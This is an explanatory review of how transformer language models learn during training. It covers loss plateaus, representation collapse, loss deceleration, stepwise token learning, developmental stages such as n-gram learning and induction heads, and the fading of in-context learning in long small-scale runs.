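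The model, which has one layer and one attention head, soon learns to copy the first number. It still gets the other outputs wrong, and the loss barely falls between about step 50 and step 150, then drops sharply. The learning rate is constant, so a warm-up can't be the cause.

Gopalani and Hu call the copied first number a partial solution, and found partial solutions in most of their tasks. A model that adds two numbers of up to four digits first learns the leading digit of the sum, which is always 0 or 1. A model that has to reorder a sequence first writes the right numbers in the wrong order. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) notes that theorists describe similar partial solutions in simpler sequence tasks as near-stationary points, where the gradient is so small that the model's weights hardly change.

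During the plateau, the model also tends to repeat the same token. Gopalani and Hu call this repetition bias and measure it as the share of output tokens that are the same as the next one. This share rises to about 80% in the first 50 steps, whereas in correct outputs it would be about 6%.

Meanwhile, the model's hidden states (its internal states at each position) become nearly parallel, which Gopalani and Hu call representation collapse. They measure it by cosine similarity,

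cos(h_i, h_j) = (h_i · h_j) / (|h_i| |h_j|),

where h_i is the final hidden state at position i. The average over pairs of output positions, leaving out the first output, rises to about 0.95. To see what this means, suppose each state is the sum of a part common to all positions and an unrelated part of its own. At a similarity of 0.95, the common part is about 4.4 times as long as the other. The states still differ, but not by much compared with what they share.

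Repetition bias doesn't require repetitive training data. In another task, Gopalani and Hu chose the inputs so that neighbouring outputs were never equal. The model then kept reusing a few tokens instead of repeating one, and the similarity still reached 0.8.

### Slow learning of attention

Gopalani and Hu attribute the plateau to the model learning only slowly where to attend. The share of attention on the positions needed for each output rises gradually from near 0 to near 0.8, partly while the loss is still flat.

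To test whether attention controls the length of the plateau, researchers multiplied the attention on the right positions by a constant c during training. In separate runs, they fixed parts of the network at their final values from the start and trained the rest.

| Change to training | Effect on the plateau | Effect on hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| None | Normal length | Similarity peaks at about 0.95 |
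| c = 10 from the start | Shorter | Peaks at about 0.6, very briefly |
| c = 0.2 or 0.5 from the start | Longer | Collapse lasts longer |
| Final attention pattern and embeddings fixed | No clear plateau | Peaks at about 0.45 |
| The same, plus what attention copies | No clear plateau, slightly faster learning | Peaks at about 0.15 |
| Only the feed-forward layer or the embeddings fixed | Plateau remains | Collapse remains |

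These results are good evidence that the plateau in this task is caused by attention being learned slowly. Gopalani and Hu acknowledge that the results do not explain why it is learned slowly.

Another of their experiments shows that collapse can occur without a plateau. The correct answer was the first number written sixteen times. The loss fell without a noticeable plateau, and a single training step raised the similarity between hidden states to about 0.5. So repetition seems to be easy for a transformer to learn, and nearly parallel hidden states don't by themselves show that training is stuck.

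### The same signs in Pythia and OLMo 2

Gopalani and Hu then looked for the same signs in early checkpoints of language models. They gave each model 100 questions from ARC-Easy, a question-answering benchmark, had it generate eight tokens per question, and compared the final hidden states for those tokens.

In Pythia models with 14 million, 1 billion, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, the average similarity between hidden states was 0.4 to 0.65 before training and rose above 0.9 within a few steps. For many questions, the models repeated one token, such as a line break, so their hidden states could have been similar simply because their inputs were the same. But the similarity was about as high when the researchers sampled tokens at random instead of always taking the most probable one, so repetition is probably not the whole explanation.

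OLMo 2 7B had a similarity of about 0.93 at step 150, its first public checkpoint after the start, and about 0.43 at step 600. The collapse therefore ended between 0.6 and 2.5 billion tokens into training. Its starting point is unknown.

A series that starts at step 150 can miss many short-lived changes early in training. He et al. broke down the readout matrix of Pythia 1B into features whose strengths change from checkpoint to checkpoint. About 24% of the features peaked early and then faded, many of them between steps 16 and 128. When they repeated the analysis without the checkpoints before step 256, only 0.02% of the features showed this pattern.

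Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, found an early collapse in both families with a different measure. They took the final hidden state of the last token in many web texts and computed its effective rank,

exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i),

where p_i is the share of the variance that lies along the i-th principal direction. If the variance is spread evenly over 100 directions, the effective rank is 100, and if it all lies along one, the effective rank is 1. The effective rank fell quickly during the learning-rate warm-up, when the models' outputs were also repetitive, and then grew two- to threefold. Gopalani and Hu compared positions within one text, whereas Li and colleagues compared different texts, so the early states seem to depend little on context in either sense.

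### Slow attention or common tokens?

Neither study shows that slow attention causes the collapse in large models. A language model could collapse merely because it has learned little beyond which tokens are common. Early in training, a model can easily lower its loss by matching its predictions at every position to the overall token frequencies. The readout computes these predictions from the hidden state, so a model that predicts the same thing everywhere will have nearly the same final hidden state everywhere. Its most probable token will also be the same everywhere, and it will repeat that token when it generates text.

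The moving-sum task has no such shortcut, because its outputs are spread almost evenly over 17 values, while some tokens in text are much more common than others. In simplified models, Li and colleagues also found that unequal token frequencies can produce phases like those they saw, provided the hidden state has far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens.

Two other papers give reasons not to infer a cause from collapse alone. *Common-Mode Collapse and Recovery in Direct Feedback Alignment* (2026) compares backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients, with an alternative method. In one synthetic task, networks trained with either method stayed close to a constant prediction for a similar time, but those trained with backpropagation did so without full collapse, so collapse didn't determine how long the plateau lasted. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training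 in Language Models* (2026) reports that a weight matrix in a 14-million-parameter OLMo model reached a much lower effective rank without harming the model's loss.

The two explanations are compatible, since a model might predict common tokens because its attention isn't useful yet. To separate them, researchers could repeat the toy intervention in Pythia 14M by fixing its embeddings and attention weights at their final values and retraining everything else. The collapse should mostly disappear if slow attention learning causes it. If common tokens are enough to cause it, it should still occur while the remaining layers learn the token frequencies. Retraining for only the first 512 steps would probably be enough to tell.

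Researchers could also train a model on artificial text in which all tokens are equally common. Collapse in that model would show that unequal token frequencies aren't necessary for it.

A check that takes less compute would use the public checkpoints to compare a model's predictions during the collapse with overall token frequencies. A close match would show that the model has learned little more than those frequencies, but it would not explain why.

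### The average loss slows down instead

The clearest description of the loss curve itself comes from Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*. They trained models of 14 to 472 million parameters and also analysed the loss curves of OLMo 1B and 7B. With both axes logarithmic, each curve looks like two straight lines, a steep one followed by a shallow one. They call the bend between them loss deceleration. After the bend, the loss at step T is roughly

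L_T = L_d · (t_d / T)^(r_d),

where t_d is the step at the bend, L_d is the loss there, and r_d is the slope of the second line. The last column of the table follows from r_d.

| Model | Step at the bend | Loss at the bend | Final loss | Fall in loss per doubling of training after the bend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 5,900 | 4.05 | 3.88 | 0.9% |
| 472M | 4,600 | 3.16 | 2.80 | 2.4% |
| OLMo 1B | 3,700 | 2.86 | 2.40 | 2.3% |
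| OLMo 7B | 4,600 | 2.64 | 2.03 | 3.6% |

OLMo 7B's loss curve is nearly the reverse of a toy curve, in which the loss is flat at first and then falls fast. A uniform guess among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of about 10.8. Measured from there, OLMo 7B makes over 90% of its total improvement in the first 4,600 steps, before the curve bends and the loss starts to fall more slowly.

The loss keeps falling during the slow part of the curve, and no sudden drop follows, so this part isn't a plateau like those in toy runs either. The 14-million-parameter model comes closest to one, as its loss falls by only 0.17 after the bend, but such a small model may have little room to improve.

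The main exception to the smooth curve is a small bump that Olsson and colleagues found at the point in training where induction heads form. A fit with one bend could miss a bump that small, so these results rule out a long plateau but not brief ones.

Mircea and colleagues explain the slowdown by what they call zero-sum learning, in which improvement on some tokens comes with worse predictions on others. They measure how far the changes cancel out as

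D = 1 − |Σ Δℓ_i| / Σ |Δℓ_i|,

where Δℓ_i is the change in the loss on token i. For example, if one token's loss falls by 0.3 and another's rises by 0.2, D is 0.8. The change in the average loss is then M(1 − D), where M is the average size of the individual changes.

Each measurement compares a model at a given step with the same model at twice that step. During the slowdown, the average size of the change in a token's loss (M) falls from 0.75 to 0.5 nats, while the fraction of that change that cancels out across tokens (D) rises from 0.5 to 0.95. The change in the average loss, M(1 − D), therefore shrinks from 0.375 to 0.025 nats. That is a factor of 15, of which cancellation accounts for a factor of 10.

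Some of this movement may be fluctuation rather than learning. Mircea and colleagues found less cancellation over longer intervals, as one would expect if the loss on some tokens rises only temporarily. In either case, the losses on individual tokens can change a lot while the average stays nearly flat.

### How sudden drops can add up to a smooth curve

Suppose a model has to learn many separate skills. Skill 1 matters for a large share of tokens, and skill k matters for 1/k² as many (a quarter as many for skill 2). The model learns a skill instantly once it has seen a fixed number of relevant tokens, so skill k takes k² times as long as skill 1. Until the model learns a skill, that skill adds to the average loss in proportion to its share of tokens. If skill 1 adds 1 nat, all the skills together add about 1.64 nats at the start.

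| Training time (skill 1 = 1) | Skills learned | Remaining loss (nats) | Size of the latest drop (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.645 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.395 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.221 | 0.063 |
| 64 | 8 | 0.118 | 0.016 |
| 256 | 16 | 0.061 | 0.004 |
| 1,024 | 32 | 0.031 | 0.001 |

The loss on each skill stays flat and then drops instantly. After the first few drops, the rest are too small to see in the total loss. The remaining loss roughly halves each time training gets four times longer, so its curve is close to a straight line on logarithmic axes.

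This would explain why a toy run has a plateau and a large run doesn't. A toy task consists of one or two skills, so their drops make up most of the loss curve. It would also explain why the loss curve of a large run has a visible bump when induction heads form, since copying helps with many tokens and the model learns it early. Later abilities can appear just as suddenly without visibly changing the average loss.

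When skills are learned matters as much as how many there are. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) compares two versions of BERT, a model that fills in missing words. In the standard version, the ability to use context improves suddenly for every context length at once. In a version trained with a grammar-related attention pattern suppressed, it improves first for long contexts and then for successively shorter ones, and the loss declines much more gradually. According to the paper, the staggered timing may not be the reason for the more gradual decline.

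### Evidence from individual tokens

To find drops in loss that the average hides, *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) tracks each token's loss separately and splits each weight update into components along perpendicular directions. It estimates each component's effect on a token's loss as the slope of the loss in that direction times the distance moved, with a correction for curvature. Adding up these effects over training gives a curve for each token and direction, and the paper then groups tokens with similar curves.

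They first tried this on a 9-million-parameter model that adds three-digit numbers. Ordinary loss curves for single tokens separated the digits of the answer but not the cases that require carrying a 1. Carries made up at most 51% of any group based on ordinary curves, but up to 97% of a group based on the split curves. Also, 36% of the groups based on split curves had their main change after step 1,000, when the average loss was already flat, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary curves.

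They then trained a 40-million-parameter model on Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group of tokens with a simple grammatical description. In one group, "to" or "from" follows the first clause of a sentence. The split curves changed suddenly at various times, while the ordinary loss curves for the same tokens were smooth.

The method can find skills that the average loss hides, but it is worse at showing that the model learns them suddenly. Kangaslahti and colleagues define the start of a breakthrough as the point where a curve accelerates most. Even a gradual curve has such a point, so the 36% figure shows when the main changes happen but not how sudden they are. For each direction, the researchers also excluded the tokens whose loss rose, about half of the total. Both models are also much smaller than Pythia 12B or OLMo 2 7B.

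Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, tested the idea at a larger scale. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens, as many as Pythia, and recorded its loss on individual tokens of a fixed text. To each token's curve they fitted

loss at step t = final loss + Δ · [1 − σ(λ(t − τ))],

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The curve starts flat, falls by Δ around step τ, and becomes flat again. The larger λ is, the more sudden the fall.

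The tokens' losses fell in similar shapes but at very different times, with many tokens learned early and fewer later. When Wang and colleagues gave every token the same average shape and varied only the timing, they still reproduced how fast the overall loss fell. The same tokens also improved at similar times in three runs with different random seeds, so the falls are probably not mostly noise.

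This is the best evidence so far that many drops can add up to a large run's loss curve. But the shape of the drops comes partly from the choice of formula. An S-curve with a small λ also fits a slow decline, and the average of any set of curves that fits every token well will roughly match the run's loss curve.

Wang and colleagues also changed the training data of a smaller model to favour texts with many tokens that they estimated it would learn between steps 2,000 and 3,800. The loss on held-out text then fell 11% faster. This supports those estimates, but the new data could also have sped up training if the model learned those tokens gradually over that period.

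### Why the argument is hard to refute

We can't settle the matter from the average loss, because it would have almost the same shape as in the example above if the loss on every token fell smoothly in proportion to 1/√t.

Even losses on single tokens may not reveal plateaus, because a prediction can depend on several skills. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) compares models of different sizes and finds that as size increases, the loss falls abruptly on some tokens and gradually on others. It suggests that if models learn in discrete units, the loss falls abruptly when a prediction depends on one unit and gradually when it depends on many. This may be true, but then a gradual curve can never count as evidence against discrete units, because one can always divide the skill further.

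The measurements by Mircea and colleagues rule out the simplest version, in which every token's loss only falls, whether in one drop or several. No changes would then cancel out, and D would be zero. D is close to 1 for most of training, so any realistic version must also allow for tokens whose loss sometimes rises, as Wang and colleagues do in their fits.

A fair test would measure a skill defined in advance, using tokens that depend on little else. Translation in Pythia 12B is a good candidate because its accuracy rises gradually when averaged over many words. If the model learns each word suddenly, the probability of each correct translation should jump at its own time. If most of these probabilities climb slowly over tens of billions of tokens, the argument fails for translation, unless its defenders can name the smaller skills involved. Pythia's checkpoints are close enough together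 to distinguish these outcomes.

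## Do large runs pass through the same stages in the same order?

Language models of very different sizes first learn how common each word is, then longer and longer word sequences. This matches the early stages of a closely studied small language model. Toy models also learn to count things in their prompts in a fixed order, but there is no good evidence yet that large models do the same. Very little is known about which stages, if any, follow the formation of induction heads.

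### Counting symbols, then pairs

*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) trained small transformers on Markov chains, random processes where the next symbol depends only on the current one. Most of the chains had two or three symbols. Each training sequence came from a new chain with randomly drawn probabilities, so the models had to estimate the probabilities from the sequence instead of memorising them.

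Suppose a chain has the symbols a and b, and the sequence so far is

a b a b a a b a b a.

A model could predict the next symbol in three ways:

- It could guess uniformly, giving b a probability of 50%.
- It could count single symbols. Four of the ten symbols are b, so b gets 40%.
- It could count pairs. The current symbol is a, and four of the five symbols that followed an earlier a were b, so b should get a high probability.

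For pairs, the best estimate is

P(j follows i) = (c_ij + 1) / (N_i + k),

where c_ij is the number of times j has followed i, N_i is the number of times any symbol has followed i, and k is the number of symbols. The 1 and the k are there because every set of probabilities was equally likely before the sequence began. In the example, b gets (4 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 71%.

A two-layer transformer goes through these three strategies in this order. Its loss falls quickly to about the level achieved by counting single symbols, hardly improves for a long time, and then falls quickly again as its predictions come to match pair counts. By the end, the first layer attends to the preceding symbol, and the second attends to all the symbols that followed earlier copies of the current one. This is an induction head that averages over many matches. When the next symbol depends on the last two, the model goes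 through four stages and uses counts of triples in the last stage.

The order comes from how the two layers depend on each other. Edelman and colleagues worked out the first two steps of gradient descent in a simplified network, where one set of weights matches symbols and another controls how far back attention goes. The first step already moves the matching weights in the right direction, but it mostly favours attention to the current symbol over the preceding one. Attention to the preceding symbol stands out only in the second step. If the matching weights are still nearly uniform in the meantime, the network treats all earlier symbols alike, which amounts to counting single symbols.

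A model doesn't have to pass through the single-symbol stage. When Edelman and colleagues trained models on chains where single-symbol counts carry no information, the models learned to count pairs much faster and without a long plateau, even when tested on the original chains. So we should expect a large model to pass through a stage only if the strategy learned in that stage helps on its training text.

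### Five stages in a small language model

The other sequence comes from a model trained on real text. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer transformer with about 3 million parameters and no feed-forward layers on part of the Pile. They divided its 50,000 training steps into five stages.

| Stage | Steps | Main change |
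|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–900 | Predictions come within 0.3 nats of the best possible from the current token alone |
| 2 | 900–6,500 | The model starts to use token positions and improves on common sequences of three and four tokens |
| 3 | 6,500–8,500 | Two first-layer heads begin to attend to the previous token |
| 4 | 8,500–17,000 | Two second-layer heads become induction heads, and the in-context learning score improves |
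| 5 | 17,000–50,000 | No significant change found |

The stages overlap more than the table suggests. The heads that later form the induction circuit start to work together in stage 2, before this is visible in their attention patterns, and the previous-token heads keep getting stronger in stage 4.

Hoogland and colleagues set the stage boundaries using a single number, the local learning coefficient (LLC), and only then looked for changes that matched them.

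### What the local learning coefficient measures

The LLC measures how tightly the loss constrains a model's weights. If there are many ways to change the weights slightly without raising the loss, the LLC is low. More exactly, as ε shrinks, the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is at most ε higher shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is the LLC. Halving ε therefore divides the volume by about 2^λ.

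A weight adds ½ to the LLC if the loss rises with the square of the weight's displacement, and ¼ if the loss rises with the fourth power, which is flatter near the minimum. A weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing. The LLC is therefore 1.5 for a loss of x² + y² + z² and 1 for a loss of x² + y⁴ + z⁴.

Nobody can calculate the LLC of a transformer exactly, so Hoogland and colleagues estimate it by

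λ̂ = nβ · [average of ℓ(w) − ℓ(w*)],

where w* is the checkpoint's weights, ℓ is the loss, and the average is over nearby weights w. A sampling procedure finds these by taking gradient steps with added noise, while a restoring force keeps it close to w*. The factor nβ sets how strongly the sampler prefers low loss. When the loss is quadratic in a weight, the noise raises it by 1/(2nβ) on average, and multiplying by nβ gives the required ½.

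Hoogland and colleagues set nβ to about 22, so an average rise in loss of 1 nat gives an estimate of 22. That number isn't a count of the directions that matter among 3 million weights, but finding stages requires only the shape of the curve over training.

To find the boundaries, they smooth this curve and calculate its slope against the logarithm of training time. A boundary is a point where the slope is zero, or where it comes close to zero before the curve steepens again. The idea comes from Bayesian statistics. With n data points, the solution that Bayesian inference prefers is roughly the one with the lowest value of

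n · loss + λ · ln n.

The first term grows faster with n, so a more complex solution with a lower loss eventually becomes better than a simpler one. For example, a solution with a loss 0.01 nats lower and a λ 50 higher becomes better at about 54,500 data points. This theory predicts stable periods separated by switches to more complex solutions.

The theory does not fully match its use here. It assumes Bayesian inference, whereas transformers learn by gradient descent. The LLC is defined only at a minimum of the loss, which a model in mid-training has not reached, although the estimates were stable in practice. In stage 3 the LLC fell while previous-token heads formed, so the model became simpler by this measure, and Hoogland and colleagues say that no current theory accounts for such stages.

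They also acknowledge that the boundaries depend on the spacing of checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, whether the time axis is logarithmic or linear, and how small a slope has to be to count as flat. The choice of time axis doesn't affect a true peak or trough, where the slope is zero either way, but it can affect boundaries where the curve only flattens. Still, the first four stages appeared in all five training runs with different random starts. The fifth was less regular and split further in three runs.

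### A second look at the same model

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, studied which attention heads in the same small model matter for which tokens. They perturbed one head's weights at a time and measured how the loss on a particular token changed together with the overall loss. They call this measure a susceptibility. It is negative if the head helps to predict the token and positive if it hinders the prediction. The model has 16 heads, so each token in its context has 16 susceptibilities. They then used UMAP, which places similar items close together, to map the tokens at four checkpoints.

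At step 900, the end of the first stage, different kinds of tokens are still mixed on the map. They separate rapidly between steps 900 and 9,000. Tokens that complete a repeated pair move apart from the rest as the induction circuit forms. This pattern agrees with the stages found earlier. The maps of three other training runs look much the same.

The map also shows a structure the earlier study missed. Spaces, line breaks and similar tokens begin to split off from the main body in stages 2 and 3. Wang, Baker and colleagues call this group the spacing fin and connect it to counting such tokens. UMAP can distort distances between groups, so they rely only on large features that they could also check in the original data. If they are right about the fin, the table's description of stages 2 and 3 is incomplete, because it lists only the changes that Hoogland and colleagues measured.

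### Stored sequences and counts in the prompt

The two sequences differ in where their statistics come from. Both go from simple statistics to more complex ones, though, and Hoogland and colleagues call the sequences similar.

An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words or tokens. A model that gives "York" a high probability after "New" is using a 2-gram stored in its weights, because the pair is common in its training text. If it gives "Quint" a high probability after "Zorbel", it is using a 2-gram from the prompt. The same distinction applies to single words, since "the" is common in English generally, while "Zorbel" is common only in one story.

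In the Markov chain task, every sequence has its own chain, so all the useful counts come from the prompt, and training-set averages don't help predict which symbol is more likely. In the small language model, the first two stages rely on stored n-grams, and only the induction heads of the later stages use pairs from the prompt. The two sequences of stages therefore share only one step, the formation of induction heads.

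Stored statistics produce stages in toy runs too. Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, trained transformers to complete sentences from a single artificial grammar. The models first used the statistics of pairs and triples of neighbouring tokens, then gradually learned the sentences' hidden tree structure. The loss levelled off near values that Parley had calculated from the grammar. Because the grammar never changed, the models could store its rules instead of inferring new ones from each prompt.

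Do models in large runs learn short stored n-grams before long ones? And do they learn to count single tokens in the prompt before they learn to count pairs?

### Stored n-grams come in the same order at every size

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) gives a clear answer to the first question. It covers Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, including the PolyPythias repeat runs, and two sizes of GPT-2 that other researchers had retrained with several seeds.

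Michaelov and colleagues also trained 18 models of their own, using six random seeds for each of three designs: the 160-million-parameter Pythia transformer, Mamba and RWKV. Mamba and RWKV carry forward a running summary of the text instead of using attention. Each of the 18 models, called Parc, was trained on about 2 billion tokens and has 73 checkpoints. Michaelov and colleagues report a total of 1,418 model instances, but this is probably an undercount, because the Parc checkpoints account for 1,314 of them, which leaves only about two for each of the more than 50 Pythia runs.

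Michaelov and colleagues took words from sentences that none of the models had seen in training, and compared each model's log probability for a word with the word's n-gram log probability in the training text, for n from 1 to 5. In every model, the correlation between the two peaked first for single words, then for pairs, then for triples and so on. As the correlation with longer n-grams rose, the correlation with shorter ones fell, and it fell further in larger models.

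These measures overlap, since a word that is common overall is usually also common after the preceding four words. To separate them, Michaelov and colleagues fitted a regression at each checkpoint:

log p(word) = a + b₁ · F + b₅ · G + b_s · S.

Here F is the word's log frequency, G is its log probability given the four preceding words, and S is the similarity in meaning between the word and its context. S is measured by comparing the word's vector from fastText, a separate tool, with the average vector of the words before it. All the variables are on a common scale so that their coefficients can be compared.

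The coefficients went through three phases in every model:

1. The weight on word frequency rises steeply from about zero to its peak. The weight on similarity rises too, but the weight on 5-grams stays near zero or dips slightly below it.
2. The weight on frequency falls and the weight on 5-grams rises sharply.
3. All the weights change more slowly and begin to settle.

According to the paper's abstract, these three predictors explain up to 98% of the variance in the models' log probabilities. That figure comes from the end of the first phase, when the best fit for each model is between 86% and 98%. At that point the models' predictions reflect little more than which words are common. The share of variance explained then drops, although it stays above 50% even for the largest models. The drop is greatest in the models that go on to do best on benchmarks, so it presumably reflects abilities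 that word statistics don't capture.

Random seeds hardly affect these curves. From step 80 on, the log probabilities of any two Parc models at the same step have a correlation of at least 0.93, even when one is a transformer and the other is not. The order in which the models learn n-grams therefore doesn't depend on induction heads or any other attention circuit. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the task of predicting the next word may itself produce the phases.

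The timing is less consistent. The phases generally come earlier in larger Pythia models, but the smaller GPT-2 model goes through them first. The number of training tokens doesn't explain the timing either. Models trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, generally enter each phase after fewer steps than Pythia, although each of their steps uses only a quarter as many tokens.

### Do stored n-grams come before induction heads?

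In the small language model, the first stage ends at step 900 and induction heads form after step 8,500, so the model stores pairs well before it develops induction. In Pythia, only single words are certain to come before induction. In all but the two smallest sizes, the three predictors explain at least half of the variance after step 32, mostly because of word frequency, and induction heads start to form after step 512.

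The evidence for longer n-grams is indirect. Michaelov and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which heads that use n-grams from the prompt appeared only after the model had learned to predict n-grams from its training data. One is *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) by Bietti and colleagues. According to Edelman and colleagues, most of the text in its task follows fixed bigram statistics, but after certain trigger tokens the model has to copy a continuation from earlier in the same sequence. The task therefore requires n-grams from both the training data and the prompt.

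This order also has a plausible explanation, since learning stored triples may help to build the first half of an induction circuit. That half is a previous-token head, which can help with stored triples too. Hoogland and colleagues saw some first-layer heads begin to attend more to the previous token in stage 2, while the model was learning common triples.

Researchers could test this directly on the Parc models by computing prefix-matching scores for the existing checkpoints and comparing them with the published n-gram curves. Each Parc training step used 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens. With the same setting, Aoyama and colleagues' models formed induction heads after an average of 426 million tokens, which corresponds to about step 810 in a Parc run. With 73 checkpoints spread over 4,000 steps, and six seeds, the Parc transformers probably have several checkpoints on either side of this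 point. If stored pairs and triples peak clearly before induction heads begin to form, the small model's order holds at 160 million parameters.

### Do large models count single tokens in the prompt first?

The study by Michaelov and colleagues can't answer this question, because its n-gram probabilities all come from the training text and its test items are single sentences, which contain few repeated words.

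*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* reports that, at step 512, having seen a random sequence before improved its five Pythia models' predictions by only 0.022 nats. A model that counted single tokens in the prompt would have gained far more. Suppose the sequence has 50 different tokens, from a vocabulary of about 50,000. On the second pass, a model that relied fully on these counts would give each of these tokens a probability of about 1/50, a gain of ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, over a uniform guess. Even if the model gave only 1% of its probability to tokens already in the prompt, and spread the rest evenly, it would gain 2.4 nats.

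At step 512, then, these models made almost no use of information about which tokens had occurred in a random sequence. By the next checkpoint, at step 1,000, they had strong induction heads. If they went through a stage of counting single tokens on such sequences, it fell between these two checkpoints and lasted less than 488 steps.

The Pythia models may also have skipped the stage, as the toy models did when single-symbol counts were useless. But these counts are useful in real text, where a name or technical term that has appeared once is likely to appear again. Pythia might therefore have learned to favour repeated words in ordinary documents but not repeated tokens in random sequences.

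A better test would be to give early checkpoints the two-symbol sequences of Edelman and colleagues and check which of the three strategies the checkpoints' predictions match. This would require no training, but Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, so the more closely spaced checkpoints of Aoyama and colleagues would be more suitable.

### Are the boundaries sharp?

The evidence for a consistent order is much stronger than the evidence for sharp boundaries between stages. Michaelov and colleagues divide their first two phases at the peak of the frequency coefficient, but a gradual change can also produce a peak. The start of their third phase is even vaguer, because it is defined only as the point where the changes begin to slow down.

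The LLC could in principle do better, because it can reveal a pause between stages without anyone deciding in advance what to measure. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) estimated it for Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters at checkpoints throughout training. Nobody knows the true LLC of a model this large, so the researchers compared their estimates with how far each model could be compressed before its loss rose by a set amount. Models with a higher estimated LLC were harder to compress. When the compression stored weights with fewer bits, the relation was linear over a large part of training.

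The compression test doesn't depend on the sampling procedure behind the LLC, so it is a useful check on the estimates, and it suggests that they capture something real in large models. But Urdshals and colleagues were studying compression and did not set out to divide Pythia's training into stages, so the five-stage result still needs to be tested at scale with the method that produced it.

One obstacle is the compute needed to estimate the LLC. Estimating it at every checkpoint of the 3-million-parameter model took about 200 hours on one A100 GPU, and Hoogland and colleagues report that the compute required grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. At that rate, the same analysis of Pythia 12B would take about 800,000 GPU-hours, 11 times as many as training the model did. For their repeat runs they used fewer samples, which cut the time to about 2 hours per run on a TPU,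 Google's AI chip. With the same scaling, Pythia 12B would take about 8,000 TPU-hours, which is a lot of compute but possible. However, using fewer samples makes the estimates noisier, so a brief pause in the curve is harder to detect.

The gaps between Pythia's checkpoints are another obstacle, because two stages that meet inside a gap will seem to have a sharp boundary.

Hoogland and colleagues expect the changes between stages to be more gradual in larger models. The phases that van der Wal and colleagues found in Pythia's weights were also less regular in larger models, though these phases may have little to do with n-grams or induction heads.

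### What comes after induction heads?

In the small language model, the fifth stage takes up two thirds of training, and no one has tied it to a particular new ability. It may be more than one stage, since it splits further in some runs. Hoogland and colleagues draw no conclusions from these splits, because their estimates are noisy late in training.

A two-layer model may have little left to learn by then. Large models keep learning, but their later development doesn't divide neatly into stages. In the regressions of Michaelov and colleagues, the early phases are followed by one long third phase in which the coefficients settle. During this phase the larger Pythia models begin to outperform the smaller ones on benchmarks. The part of their predictions that the regression doesn't explain must therefore contain much of what makes the larger models useful.

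One late change appears in the models' internal states. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) cites Li and colleagues' finding that the effective rank of these states falls again after its early recovery, as the states become concentrated along a few main directions. This could be a late stage, but the finding describes the shape of the states and doesn't identify anything the model has learned to do.

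Studies of particular tasks give more concrete results, but the stages occur in a less regular order. In Yang and colleagues' rule-combining task, fewer than half of the successful training runs clearly followed the expected order. One likely reason is that combining new rules rarely helps a model predict ordinary text, whereas knowing which words are common helps with almost any text.

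## Why does in-context learning fade in small runs that go on long enough?

In some small runs, the model learns to use the examples in its prompt, then gradually stops using them as training continues. According to most explanations, a strategy based on stored information fits the training data slightly better than in-context learning but takes longer to learn. These explanations differ on why in-context learning appears first, and evidence from small runs conflicts on whether larger models should lose it sooner.

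### A decline that the task didn't require

In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained models on the character-labelling task of Chan and colleagues for up to 100 times as long as the earlier study had. As before, the model can label the last character, the query, either by copying the label of a matching character in the prompt or by recalling the label from its weights. All the training sequences were bursty, so the prompt always contained three examples from the query's class.

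Two tests on altered sequences distinguish these strategies. In the in-context test, the prompt shows four drawings from each of two classes, and the classes are randomly assigned the labels 0 and 1 for each sequence. Stored labels therefore don't help, and guessing is right 50% of the time. In the in-weights test, classes keep their usual labels, but no example in the prompt belongs to the query's class, so only a stored label helps.

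In a 12-layer model, accuracy on the in-context test rose to a peak and then slowly fell until the ability was gone. Meanwhile, accuracy on the in-weights test rose slowly and the training loss kept falling. Chan and colleagues saw only the rise in the same setting because they stopped at 500,000 steps, before the peak. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same early rise and gradual decline on this kind of data.

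The decline was surprising because the prompt always contained the answer. Chan and colleagues had seen ICL fade before, but some of their training sequences lacked a matching example to copy from, so the model had to store labels too. In the new runs, the model already labelled every training query correctly by copying, so nothing seemed to force it to store 1,600 labels as well.

Repeated sequences can't explain the decline either, since the task allows about 10^27 different sequences and the longest runs used 1.6 billion. But the pairing of each class with its label does repeat. Each class is the query about a million times over the longest runs.

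### What speeds up or slows the decline

Singh and colleagues varied the model and the data, with two random seeds per experiment.

| Change | Peak of ICL | Decline afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| More layers | No consistent effect | About as steep |
| Wider internal state | Higher | Gentler |
| 20 drawings per class instead of 10 | Higher | Steeper |
| 12,800 classes instead of 1,600 | Higher | Gentler |
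| Class frequencies follow Zipf's law (exponent 1) | Much later | Gentler |
| Much more unequal frequencies (exponent 2) | ICL never appears | – |
| Moderate L2 regularisation | Present | None during the run |

Adding more classes has a different effect from adding more data per class. With 256,000 labelled drawings in total, ICL was stronger and lasted longer when the drawings were spread over 12,800 classes than over 1,600. Each class appears less often in training when there are more of them, which probably makes the model slower to memorize labels.

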